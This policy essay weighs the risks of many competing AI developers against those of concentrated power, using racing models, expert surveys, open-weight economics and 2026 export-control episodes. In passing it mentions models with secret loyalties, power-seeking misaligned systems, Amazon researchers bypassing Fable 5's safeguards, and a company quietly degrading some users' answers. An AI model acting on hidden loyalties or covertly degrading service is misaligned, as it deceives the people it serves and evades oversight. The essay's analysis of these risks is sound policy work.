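| Independent failures, 1% each | 5% | 39% |
| Half of each developer's 1% comes from a flaw they all share | 3% | 23% |
| All of each developer's 1% comes from a shared flaw | 1% | 1% |
| Independent, but each developer's risk drops to 0.1% when there are fifty | 5% | 5% |
| Independent, but each developer's risk doubles to 2% when there are fifty | 5% | 64% |

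A shared flaw might come from a training method that all developers use. Such a flaw makes a disaster somewhere less likely than independent flaws would, but only because the failures happen together. If all fifty developers fail at once, none has a working system to help limit the damage.

As the number of developers grows, the risk from each could fall if customers could recognise safer products and switch to them, or rise if competition pushes developers to cut corners. If the number grew from five to fifty, the risk from each would have to fall to less than a tenth of what it was for the total to fall, and competition seems unlikely to reduce it that much.

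The formula also assumes that one failure is a disaster for everyone. If the other developers could contain a rogue system, extra developers might do more good than harm. The formula leaves out the gradual loss of control that competition can cause even if no firm has a disaster.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers can also judge the same decision differently. Suppose publishing a certain model would do net harm, with a value of −1 on a scale where 0 is neutral. Five developers could each publish such a model. They all want what is best for the world, and they estimate the value of publishing as −2.1, −1.4, −1.2, −0.6 and +0.3. The average estimate is correct, and four of the five keep their models private, but the fifth publishes and everyone gets the model.

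When any developer can go ahead with a release alone, having more developers raises the chance that one of them will mistake a harmful release for a good one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. If a release does one unit of net harm, and developers judge its value independently with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, each developer has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one does so is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten. This can happen even if no developer is selfish or reckless. Developers also stand to gain money or attention from a release, which makes them more likely to overestimate its value.

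The curse also applies when a plan needs everyone's cooperation, because any one member of the group can spoil it. A pause in AI development that every developer must join is such a plan, so having more developers makes it harder to arrange.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the developers share their evidence, or hold a vote and accept the result. With five developers, a majority vote would cut the chance of the harmful release from 58% to 3%. The developers could also obey a common law, but if each country sets its own, the most permissive country decides whether the release can happen. In 1974 American microbiologists set a precedent for agreeing to wait when they halted research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference the next year settled on safety guidelines.

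Developers who can't talk to one another can still protect themselves by being more cautious. Each should ask what it would mean if it were the only one in favour of acting, because its decision matters only in that case. In one of the paper's examples, a developer should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when two developers could act, and above 1 when four could. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. But this correction works only if each developer knows roughly how many others face the same choice and cares more about the common good than about winning the market.

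Acting alone has often turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether their principle would have improved history, a concession that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. Bostrom and colleagues answer that other pressures, such as deference to the Church, used to hold people back too much, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of boldness. The good record of past dissidents is also a weak guide to releasing model weights, because few dissidents could have caused millions of deaths by being wrong.

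### How racing makes developers less careful

In the curse, extra developers add extra chances of a mistake. They can also make every developer less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this effect:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which luck sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
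- The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

When μ is large, ability mostly decides the race. When μ is small, a team can easily win by skimping on safety.

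Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

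or at complete safety if the result is above 1. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning anyway, so it loses less by cutting safety. Hostility and the number of teams enter the formula in the same way, so halving the hostility makes the race exactly as much safer as halving the number of teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when each knows every team's. The table shows the results of their formulas with μ set at 2.

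| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The chance of disaster is higher with five teams than with two in every case here, and it is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. If everyone can see everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the hostility between teams, up to a maximum of 1. The danger then comes from a narrow lead, whichever team holds it. For example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

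More teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. When e is 0.5 and μ is 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

In this model only the winner can cause a disaster, so extra teams raise the risk solely by changing how the winner behaves. In reality the losers' systems could surely go wrong too, so the calculation with independent failures also applies and the total risk is higher.

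### What later models change

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to one another. In newer models, developers can slow down, watch what happens and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers two firms whose AI becomes dangerous when it gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed rate. When the firms are equally advanced, both pause if they are only slightly past the safe limit, but both race if they are far past it.

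Information has the opposite effect when developers can respond to each other repeatedly. Secret progress makes it harder for the firms to keep a slower pace, because neither can be sure that the other has slowed. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a delay in seeing what rivals have done can likewise keep a race going forever, and doubts about whether rivals are rational are even worse. A developer with only one decision to make has a reason to hurry if it knows that a rival is close behind. If it can respond month by month, it can use the same knowledge to reward a rival that slows down. AI developers release models every few weeks, so the repeated version seems closer to their situation, at least until one of them believes that the next step will decide the race.

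*Racing to Ruin* also finds that a high risk does not stop a race unless the risk grows as the technology advances. If the danger is severe but will be no worse next year, a firm gains nothing by stopping where it is.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect the result to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. In a smaller market, giving each firm more resources can reduce the danger, because the firm can then put more into safety as well as speed.

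Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect. He considers the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering work of machine learning to surpassing human scientists in every field. He borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and then changes the number of companies and the rules.

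| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months (assumed) | 75% (assumed) |
| Four or five racing companies | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't help to win the market | 55 months | 12% |
| A common speed limit, set to suit all the companies together | 69 months | 6% |

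The figures are illustrations that depend heavily on the assumed 75%, so the comparison between them is more useful. A racing company counts only its own share of the harm it might cause, and it could lose the market by delaying, so it slows down only if another month of delay reduces the danger a great deal. With three companies, removing the threat of losing the market cuts the risk far more than removing one of the companies does. In this model, the reward for coming first therefore matters more than the number of competitors.

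For most of these results, Gan assumes that adding companies doesn't change the total danger at a given speed. When he instead gives each company its own fixed danger, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises with each company added, from one to five.

Gan also finds that the race would end if every company published its research findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Downloadable models don't end the race, because developers publish them late and keep many of their methods private, and foreign rivals can use them too.

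There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's last move. If companies behave the same way, adding developers would mostly add companies that are behind, which are the most tempted to compromise on safety. But a laboratory game leaves out lawyers, boards and customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing can lose business to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have still adopted similar safety measures, though there is little evidence yet on whether these work in the long run.

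### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies allow for competitive pressure by letting the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has already released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines these policies. The reasoning behind them is that the second release would add little risk.

GovAI gives several reasons why the total risk could still rise. A company can easily misjudge how capable or how well protected a competitor's model is. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms additional people, even though the first was already available.

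These policies also link the developers' failures. Suppose that each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of releasing a powerful model with poor safeguards. The chance that at least one does is 41%. Without such policies, the other four would probably keep their protections. With them, one careless release could lead the others to lower their safeguards to the same level. The more developers there are, the more likely one is to start this process. Standards could also slip gradually, one small reduction at a time.

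### One Western project or several?

If extra developers are dangerous, governments could merge them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, considers combining all the Western projects, or closing all but the leading one. Nearly all of them are American, so in practice the US government would heavily influence the remaining project.

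A merger would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. It would also end some useful rivalry, since competing companies have reasons to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Regulation might restrain the worst of their racing without a merger.

It is unclear how merging Western AI projects would affect the race with China. Pooling their chips could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down at the dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to delay the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. A large government project could also be slow and bureaucratic. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it harder to let it pause.

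A single project would have fewer systems to protect and the government's best security experts to protect them, but it would also attract more determined thieves. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. If it instead had an independent 30% chance at each of three projects, it would steal at least one model 66% of the time. Three projects would be as safe as one only if the chance at each were about 21%. Forethought thinks the government could set high enough security standards for several companies, but admits its authors are not security experts.

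They worry most about how much power a single project would have. It would have no rival with the expertise to notice secret loyalties built into its models, and no competitor pushing it to sell its best models instead of keeping them. It would also be closer to the president than any one of several companies could be. Rules could limit all this, but a project that powerful might ignore them. A footnote to the essay adds that fierce competition can also hide secret loyalties, because it gives chief executives an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal them.

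The essay concludes that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, but that nobody should be confident either way. It suggests that how well either arrangement is run matters more than whether there is one project or several. In January 2026 Forethought also published *The International AGI Project Series*, which considers a project run jointly by several governments, but Forethought does not plan to continue most of that work.

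#### Another project, another gamble

A reader of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* commented that the essay had missed an important objection. Each new project is another chance to create a misaligned system, even if nobody is racing. Killing or threatening people is easier than protecting them, so one misaligned system could outweigh several good ones. A well-behaved system that arrived three months before a dangerous one might not help much. The reader thought it would be better to develop systems slowly, inspect each one, and use the safe ones to improve the odds before developing another.

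Davidson replied that one good project could also make the others safer. It might find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to systems that seek power. It might also show that a company can be careful and still make money, which would leave the others without an excuse for being careless. The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable discoveries to competitors.

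The same formula applies to successes. If each project has a 20% chance of finding a reliable method of alignment, five projects have a 67% chance of finding it at least once. The extra projects help only if one of them finds the method before another causes a disaster, and if the others then adopt it. That is more plausible while AI systems are weak enough for people to recover from failures. Davidson accepted that the balance could shift against having many projects once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. He later wrote that two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six.

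The reader's objection is about the number of dangerous systems rather than the number of organisations. One project that trains a risky new model every month produces twelve a year, while three projects that each train one a year produce three. Merging companies therefore reduces this danger only if the merged project trains fewer risky models than the separate companies would have. Rules requiring every developer to test each model before training the next could have the same effect without a merger.

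People's conclusions also depend on which disaster they consider more likely. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thinks it is 50% has much more reason to accept the political dangers of a single project if it means fewer developers risking that catastrophe.

### How experts rate the two dangers

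*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method in late 2025, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The risks included the centralisation of power and competition, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

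| | Competition | Centralised power |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue | 16.6% | 18.0% |
| Range of uncertainty in that average | 12.0–21.6% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with practical countermeasures | 7% | 11% |

A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something like democracy, so the percentages are not estimates of the chance of mass death alone. The category for centralised power also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which could happen without anyone seizing power.

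The experts' averages are too close to show that either danger is worse. They suggest that governments would gain little by ending competition if doing so centralised power. The experts also expected countermeasures to reduce the danger from competition more than the danger from centralised power, which slightly favours restraining several developers over merging them. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the countermeasures, so different experts may have had very different ones in mind.

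## Does wide access protect against concentrated power?

Governments that worry about concentrated power could also try the opposite of a merger and give everybody access to capable models by letting developers publish the weights. The case for this depends on what people can do with a model that nobody can take back from them, not on who leads in AI.

### The case for openness

A company that runs a closed model can raise its price, change how it behaves or cut a customer off, whereas anyone with an open model's weights can move it to another host. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, makes this argument in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). He is responding to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who told Congress three years earlier that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path" because nobody can monitor it or revoke access to it. Krikorian says that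 a developer can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the attackers Amodei fears were never customers. The second claim goes too far, since Anthropic has banned some Claude users over possible work on biological weapons. But he is right that the power to revoke access affects law-abiding customers most.

Prices give the clearest evidence that openness helps. On 13 August 2026, DeepSeek raised the peak price of output from its V4-Pro model from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026). The same day, it published the new version's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access to the model. Any host that can run V4-Pro for less than 27 yuan per million tokens can therefore undercut DeepSeek. According to leaked notes, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that outside hosts couldn't match its costs, but the higher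 price makes it easier for them to compete without doing so.

Users of a closed service also find it hard to tell what the company has changed. Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, recalls in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic had a policy that let it quietly worsen some answers to people who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski mainly objects that Anthropic thought the decision was its to make. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and that AI needs the same scrutiny.

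Published weights let a researcher run the same version of a model a thousand times and know that nobody has altered it in between. But nobody can yet reliably find a hidden loyalty by studying a model's weights.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine add an economic argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays named after the resource curse. Like Forethought, they fear that governments and companies will stop investing in people once AI does the work. They think locking AI inside a few trusted projects to prevent a catastrophe would make this worse. They would rather defend against particular dangers, spread AI widely and strengthen democratic institutions. They especially want AI that its users control and that makes people better at their jobs, so that employers keep needing them for as long as possible.

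If everyone has powerful AI, attackers have it too. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed addressing this by speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made it easy to defend and helped it remain decentralised. People who can protect themselves have less reason to accept a central authority strong enough to stop every attacker.

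Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, also prefer defence to restriction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They contrast nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands, with resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle, because if somebody steals a model or another country builds one, the restriction fails at once and nobody has prepared for the failure. They also argue that nonproliferation reduces competition and encourages widespread reliance on the same few models.

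Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to build defences. But the time available depends on the danger. Firefox was still vulnerable to GLM-5.3 even though defenders had a head start of about five months.

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CNN's *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model after US bans foreign nationals* reported that the order applied both inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends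 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

The US government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended after learning that Amazon's researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it point out flaws in software. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the matter, says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did little to stop determined attackers, who could have used one of those models, while ordinary customers lost a good deal. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

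*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments in return, including reporting malicious activity to the government. He added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

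The episode shows that one government can cut off customers all over the world within hours, including customers it has no quarrel with. It is much weaker evidence that open models would have protected them. Few businesses can have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been available for only three days. Customers could also switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which are both closed, so competition between closed developers was enough this time. If Washington had ordered every American developer to shut out foreigners, a European ministry would have needed a downloadable model.

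Krikorian advises software developers to keep a second model ready even if they normally use a closed one. Most don't seem to do this. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of the applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in April 2026, the latest month in its data, even though OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy. Krikorian also warns that customers can get locked into a developer's "harness", the software around a model that controls what it can remember and do. A company that keeps its records and workflows in one developer's harness can't leave quickly, even if an equally good model is free.

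#### Could a government switch off an open model?

A government can't delete every copy of a published model, but it can forbid companies to host one. That would affect most users of a model as large as Kimi K3. Most people will use it through Moonshot or a licensed host, according to Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay*, which cites The New York Times.

K3's licence makes the model easier for the American government to ban. Peter Harrell, an export-control expert and former Biden administration official, is not sure that American courts would let the government prohibit the use of freely downloaded weights, which might count as exempt information. But large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3, and *Kimi's Tightrope*, by Webster and Xu, explains that the government has much clearer powers to forbid deals with foreign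 companies. The paper calls the licence's $20 million revenue threshold "comically low" and says almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. An American company could still run K3 for its own staff without a contract if it had the machines.

### Companies that can stop publishing

A developer can't take back weights it has published, but it can keep its next model's weights private. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads by January 2026, more than any other family, according to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026). Alibaba has alternated between publishing and withholding the weights of its flagship models. In September 2025 it released Qwen3-Max, its first major model without open weights. By August 2026 it had published the weights of another flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, with conditions. Huxiu reports that a company with more than $50 million in revenue needs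 a separate agreement to sell access to that model or to use it in a programming or office assistant like the ones Alibaba sells. In November Alibaba released Qwen4-Max and kept the weights private, though it promised a smaller model in the same series, according to Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026).

Chinese developers that are moving away from open models are doing so mainly for money. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from April 2026, estimates that investors from the Gulf states had put about $100 million into the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese developers therefore have to cover more of their spending from revenue. In *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, published the same month, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Alibaba's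 shift away from open models was not yet typical, and that China might lose more by giving up openness than it would save.

She has been right so far. ChinaTalk described Z.ai as one of the companies turning closed, but Z.ai went on to publish GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Moonshot published K3 and then K3.1 Pro, though it wants a share of what others earn from K3. Reuters' sources say it has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30%, in talks that were at an early stage in August.

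Competition between open developers also limits how restrictive their licences can be. In April, MiniMax published a model called M2.7 under a licence that banned all commercial use without its permission. Users objected, and two months later the licence for its M3 model required permission only for products earning more than $20 million a year. Other developers offered similar models under the MIT licence, so customers could switch. The continued supply of open models therefore requires at least one good developer to find publishing worthwhile, but it doesn't have to be any particular company. Losing Meta's best models in 2025 did little harm because other developers were ready to replace Meta, but losing all the leading Chinese developers at once would be much worse.

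### What people use and what they pay for

Krikorian writes that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the money. Both figures come from OpenRouter, but from different periods. The 4% comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which covers May to September 2025, when open models' share of the tokens was about a fifth. The one-third figure comes from the end of that year and matches *State of AI* (2025), by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Tunguz writes that the share had roughly doubled again by June 2026.

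| Period | Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter | Share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | About 20% | About 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| Late 2025 | About 33% | – | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| June 2026 (one snapshot) | 69% | – | Tunguz |

In the first period, a token from a closed model cost about six times as much as one from an open model, which accounts for the gap between open models' share of use and their share of spending. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* cites a higher estimate of open models' share of use, 48%, and puts their share of spending at about 15%, which implies that closed tokens cost about five times as much.

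These figures don't represent AI use worldwide. Nagle and Yue calculate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. Their estimate leaves out subscription chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are nearly all closed, and models that people run on their own machines, which are nearly all open. Frank Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, because it is designed for switching between models. That makes it hard to accept Aubakirova and colleagues' description of their OpenRouter data as representative.

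Counting tokens also favours open models, because people use them for jobs such as programming agents, where one task can use an enormous amount of text. Counting requests instead gives Google alone a 28.7% share on OpenRouter, and Anthropic and OpenAI together about 20%, according to a Business Standard report on a Mozilla study.

Open models may still disperse power even if they receive only a small share of spending, because low prices are one benefit their supporters promise, and customers keep what they save. But revenue also funds the next generation of models. When customers use an open model through an outside host, the host collects that revenue and may owe the developer nothing. Moonshot and Alibaba rewrote their licences for this reason.

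Nagle and Yue also found many customers paying for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. They suggest that switching is costly, or that customers trust familiar brands or distrust foreign ones. Open models also seem harder to put into practice. In Mozilla's survey, 51% of organisations that adopted open models got them into regular use, compared with 63% for closed ones. So more customers could leave their supplier than do. The possibility that they will leave can still restrain the supplier, as long as it believes they would go if it treated them badly enough.

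### Swapping one government for another

In June 2026, four of the five models that handled the most tokens on OpenRouter came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Tencent and MiniMax. If a European ministry replaces American closed models with Chinese open ones, the US government can no longer cut off its access, but the ministry then relies on companies that the Chinese government can command.

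Beijing cannot disable a model that the ministry already has on its own machines, but it could order Chinese developers to stop publishing new ones. The ministry would then have to turn to American open models, which are a few months behind the Chinese ones. Herald Business reports that the Chinese authorities want their companies to compete with American ones but are also considering how to keep the benefits in China.

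Beijing can also influence what the models say, though users can undo some of that influence. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects China censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Perplexity could do this because it knew which answers to look for, and a loyalty that nobody suspected would be much harder to remove.

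The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, from India, supports open weights because they end a country's dependence on one supplier, which lets a single government switch off that country's AI overnight. A country like India has this protection now, because it can buy closed models from the United States and download open ones from China, and those two governments are unlikely to act against it together. The protection would be stronger if several other countries also had developers near the frontier.

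### Which kinds of power does it disperse?

Wide access does most to limit a firm's power to raise prices or cut customers off. If ten hosts offer the same model, none of them can charge much more than it costs to run, and a customer dropped by one host can switch to another. The model only has to be good enough for the customer's work, so it hardly matters if it is a few months behind the best models.

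Wide access also limits power over speech. A dissident can use a small model at home, even a year-old one, to translate, write or check a government's claims, and no company or official can read the questions or block the answers. But this protects only the people who make the effort. The companies behind popular assistants can still sway everyone else, however many alternatives are free to download.

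Wide access to AI doesn't by itself protect workers' bargaining power over wages. Suppose a bookkeeper charges $40 an hour, and a model can do an hour of her work for $1 of computing. If one company controls the only such model, it can charge almost $40 and keep nearly all the gain. If anyone can download the model, competition pushes the price towards $1 and her customers keep the gain. She loses her income either way. Drago and Laine recognize this problem, so they want AI that helps people do their jobs, not just AI that everyone can get. Open weights don't ensure that AI will help people in this way, and they may speed up job losses by making automation cheaper.

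Control of research depends even more on resources that a download doesn't include. Outsiders can use published weights to study how models fail and to test new safeguards, and they may discover things that the large companies would have missed. Konwinski hopes for such discoveries from a "research commons", in which universities and companies would share large computers and advanced models. He concedes that it couldn't match the budgets of the largest companies. Its members would fall further behind if AI began to speed up research inside those companies.

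Wide access to AI protects least against armed force. Having an excellent model on a laptop doesn't give a citizen any control over whom the army's robots obey. Open weights could even help a president seize power, since his officials could train a downloaded model to obey him.

Open models help defenders somewhat, since an army can use them to look for weaknesses in its own systems. But their lag behind the newest models matters far more here than it does for a shopper or a dissident. Suppose the newest model can find 100 flaws in the software that controls a country's drones, and the best downloadable one can find 90 of them. After the army fixes those 90, a plotter with the newest model still has ten to choose from and may need only one. To find those ten first, the army needs a model as good as the plotter's, and only a few companies could currently supply one.

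## Which policies still work when the leader changes or the lead shrinks?

Wide access to AI protects customers better than it protects a government against armed plotters, so governments must decide more than whether to allow open weights. But in July 2026, the American debate was mostly about whether to allow them. Moonshot had just unveiled Kimi K3, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

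### The letter and the reply

On 24 July, technology companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. It had 25 signatories on the first day, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. By 3 August it had more than 270. OpenAI and Google held back at first but later signed, while Anthropic did not sign.

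The signatories argue that open weights keep prices down, free customers from depending on one supplier, and let start-ups and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. They concede that a developer can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want the government to avoid "premature restrictions", pay for shared datasets and tests, and help start-ups and researchers get compute.

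Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune that it could raise sales of chips from firms like NVIDIA. Other signatories, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, host models that others paid to train. Google and OpenAI had less obvious reasons to sign, because they mainly sell closed models and could have gained from a crackdown on open ones.

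Dario Amodei responded for Anthropic three days after the letter appeared. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. That fear doesn't depend on whether the weights are published, since the most dangerous model might be trained in secret by a company for China's army. He worries less about misuse and badly aligned models, though he thinks open weights may make both more dangerous. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would help with neither problem, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

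Amodei instead proposes keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the chip and distillation measures, which would hold back competitors that sell similar models for much less. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business. But Amodei and the signatories are closer than they appeared in the argument, since the signatories also want legal action against unlawful copying from closed models, and Amodei opposes a ban.

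### Rules that cover only some developers

Lawmakers often put the heaviest duties on the developers of the most capable models, to spare start-ups and universities. These rules address most of the danger while those developers are far ahead, but less of it once developers outside the rules build equally capable models. It therefore matters a great deal how the rules define which developers they cover.

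The European Union's AI Act regulates models partly by how much computation went into training them. Every developer offering a general-purpose model in the EU must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also supply technical documentation, but the Act exempts developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence. Moonshot probably doesn't qualify for this exemption with Kimi K3, because large hosts need its permission to sell access to the model.

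The exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. These duties apply whoever develops the model, so a new leader from another country would have to meet them to sell in Europe.

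However, a fixed amount of computation is a poor measure of capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is well above the threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, but the two models scored about the same. If training efficiency triples every year, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations will take about a tenth as many two years later. The European Commission can add a smaller model to the list, but only after someone notices how capable it is. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the model has been published, that would not remove existing copies.

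The White House has done almost the opposite. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a June 2026 order gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and deciding which ones to call "covered frontier models". Developers take part voluntarily. Sources briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk. The framework reportedly doesn't define either condition clearly.

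A government review that covers only closed models is useful while those models are ahead. With the lags researchers measured in 2026, a hacking ability that the government reviews in a closed model will appear four to seven months later in an unreviewed model that anyone can download. If an open model took the lead, the review would not cover the most capable model in the world.

The difference in treatment may be larger than the framework suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Critics quoted in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warn that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push businesses towards Chinese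 ones. The Cato Institute argues that policy should not favour one way of releasing models over another. It is mainly worried about restrictions on open models, but the same objection applies to a review that examines only closed ones.

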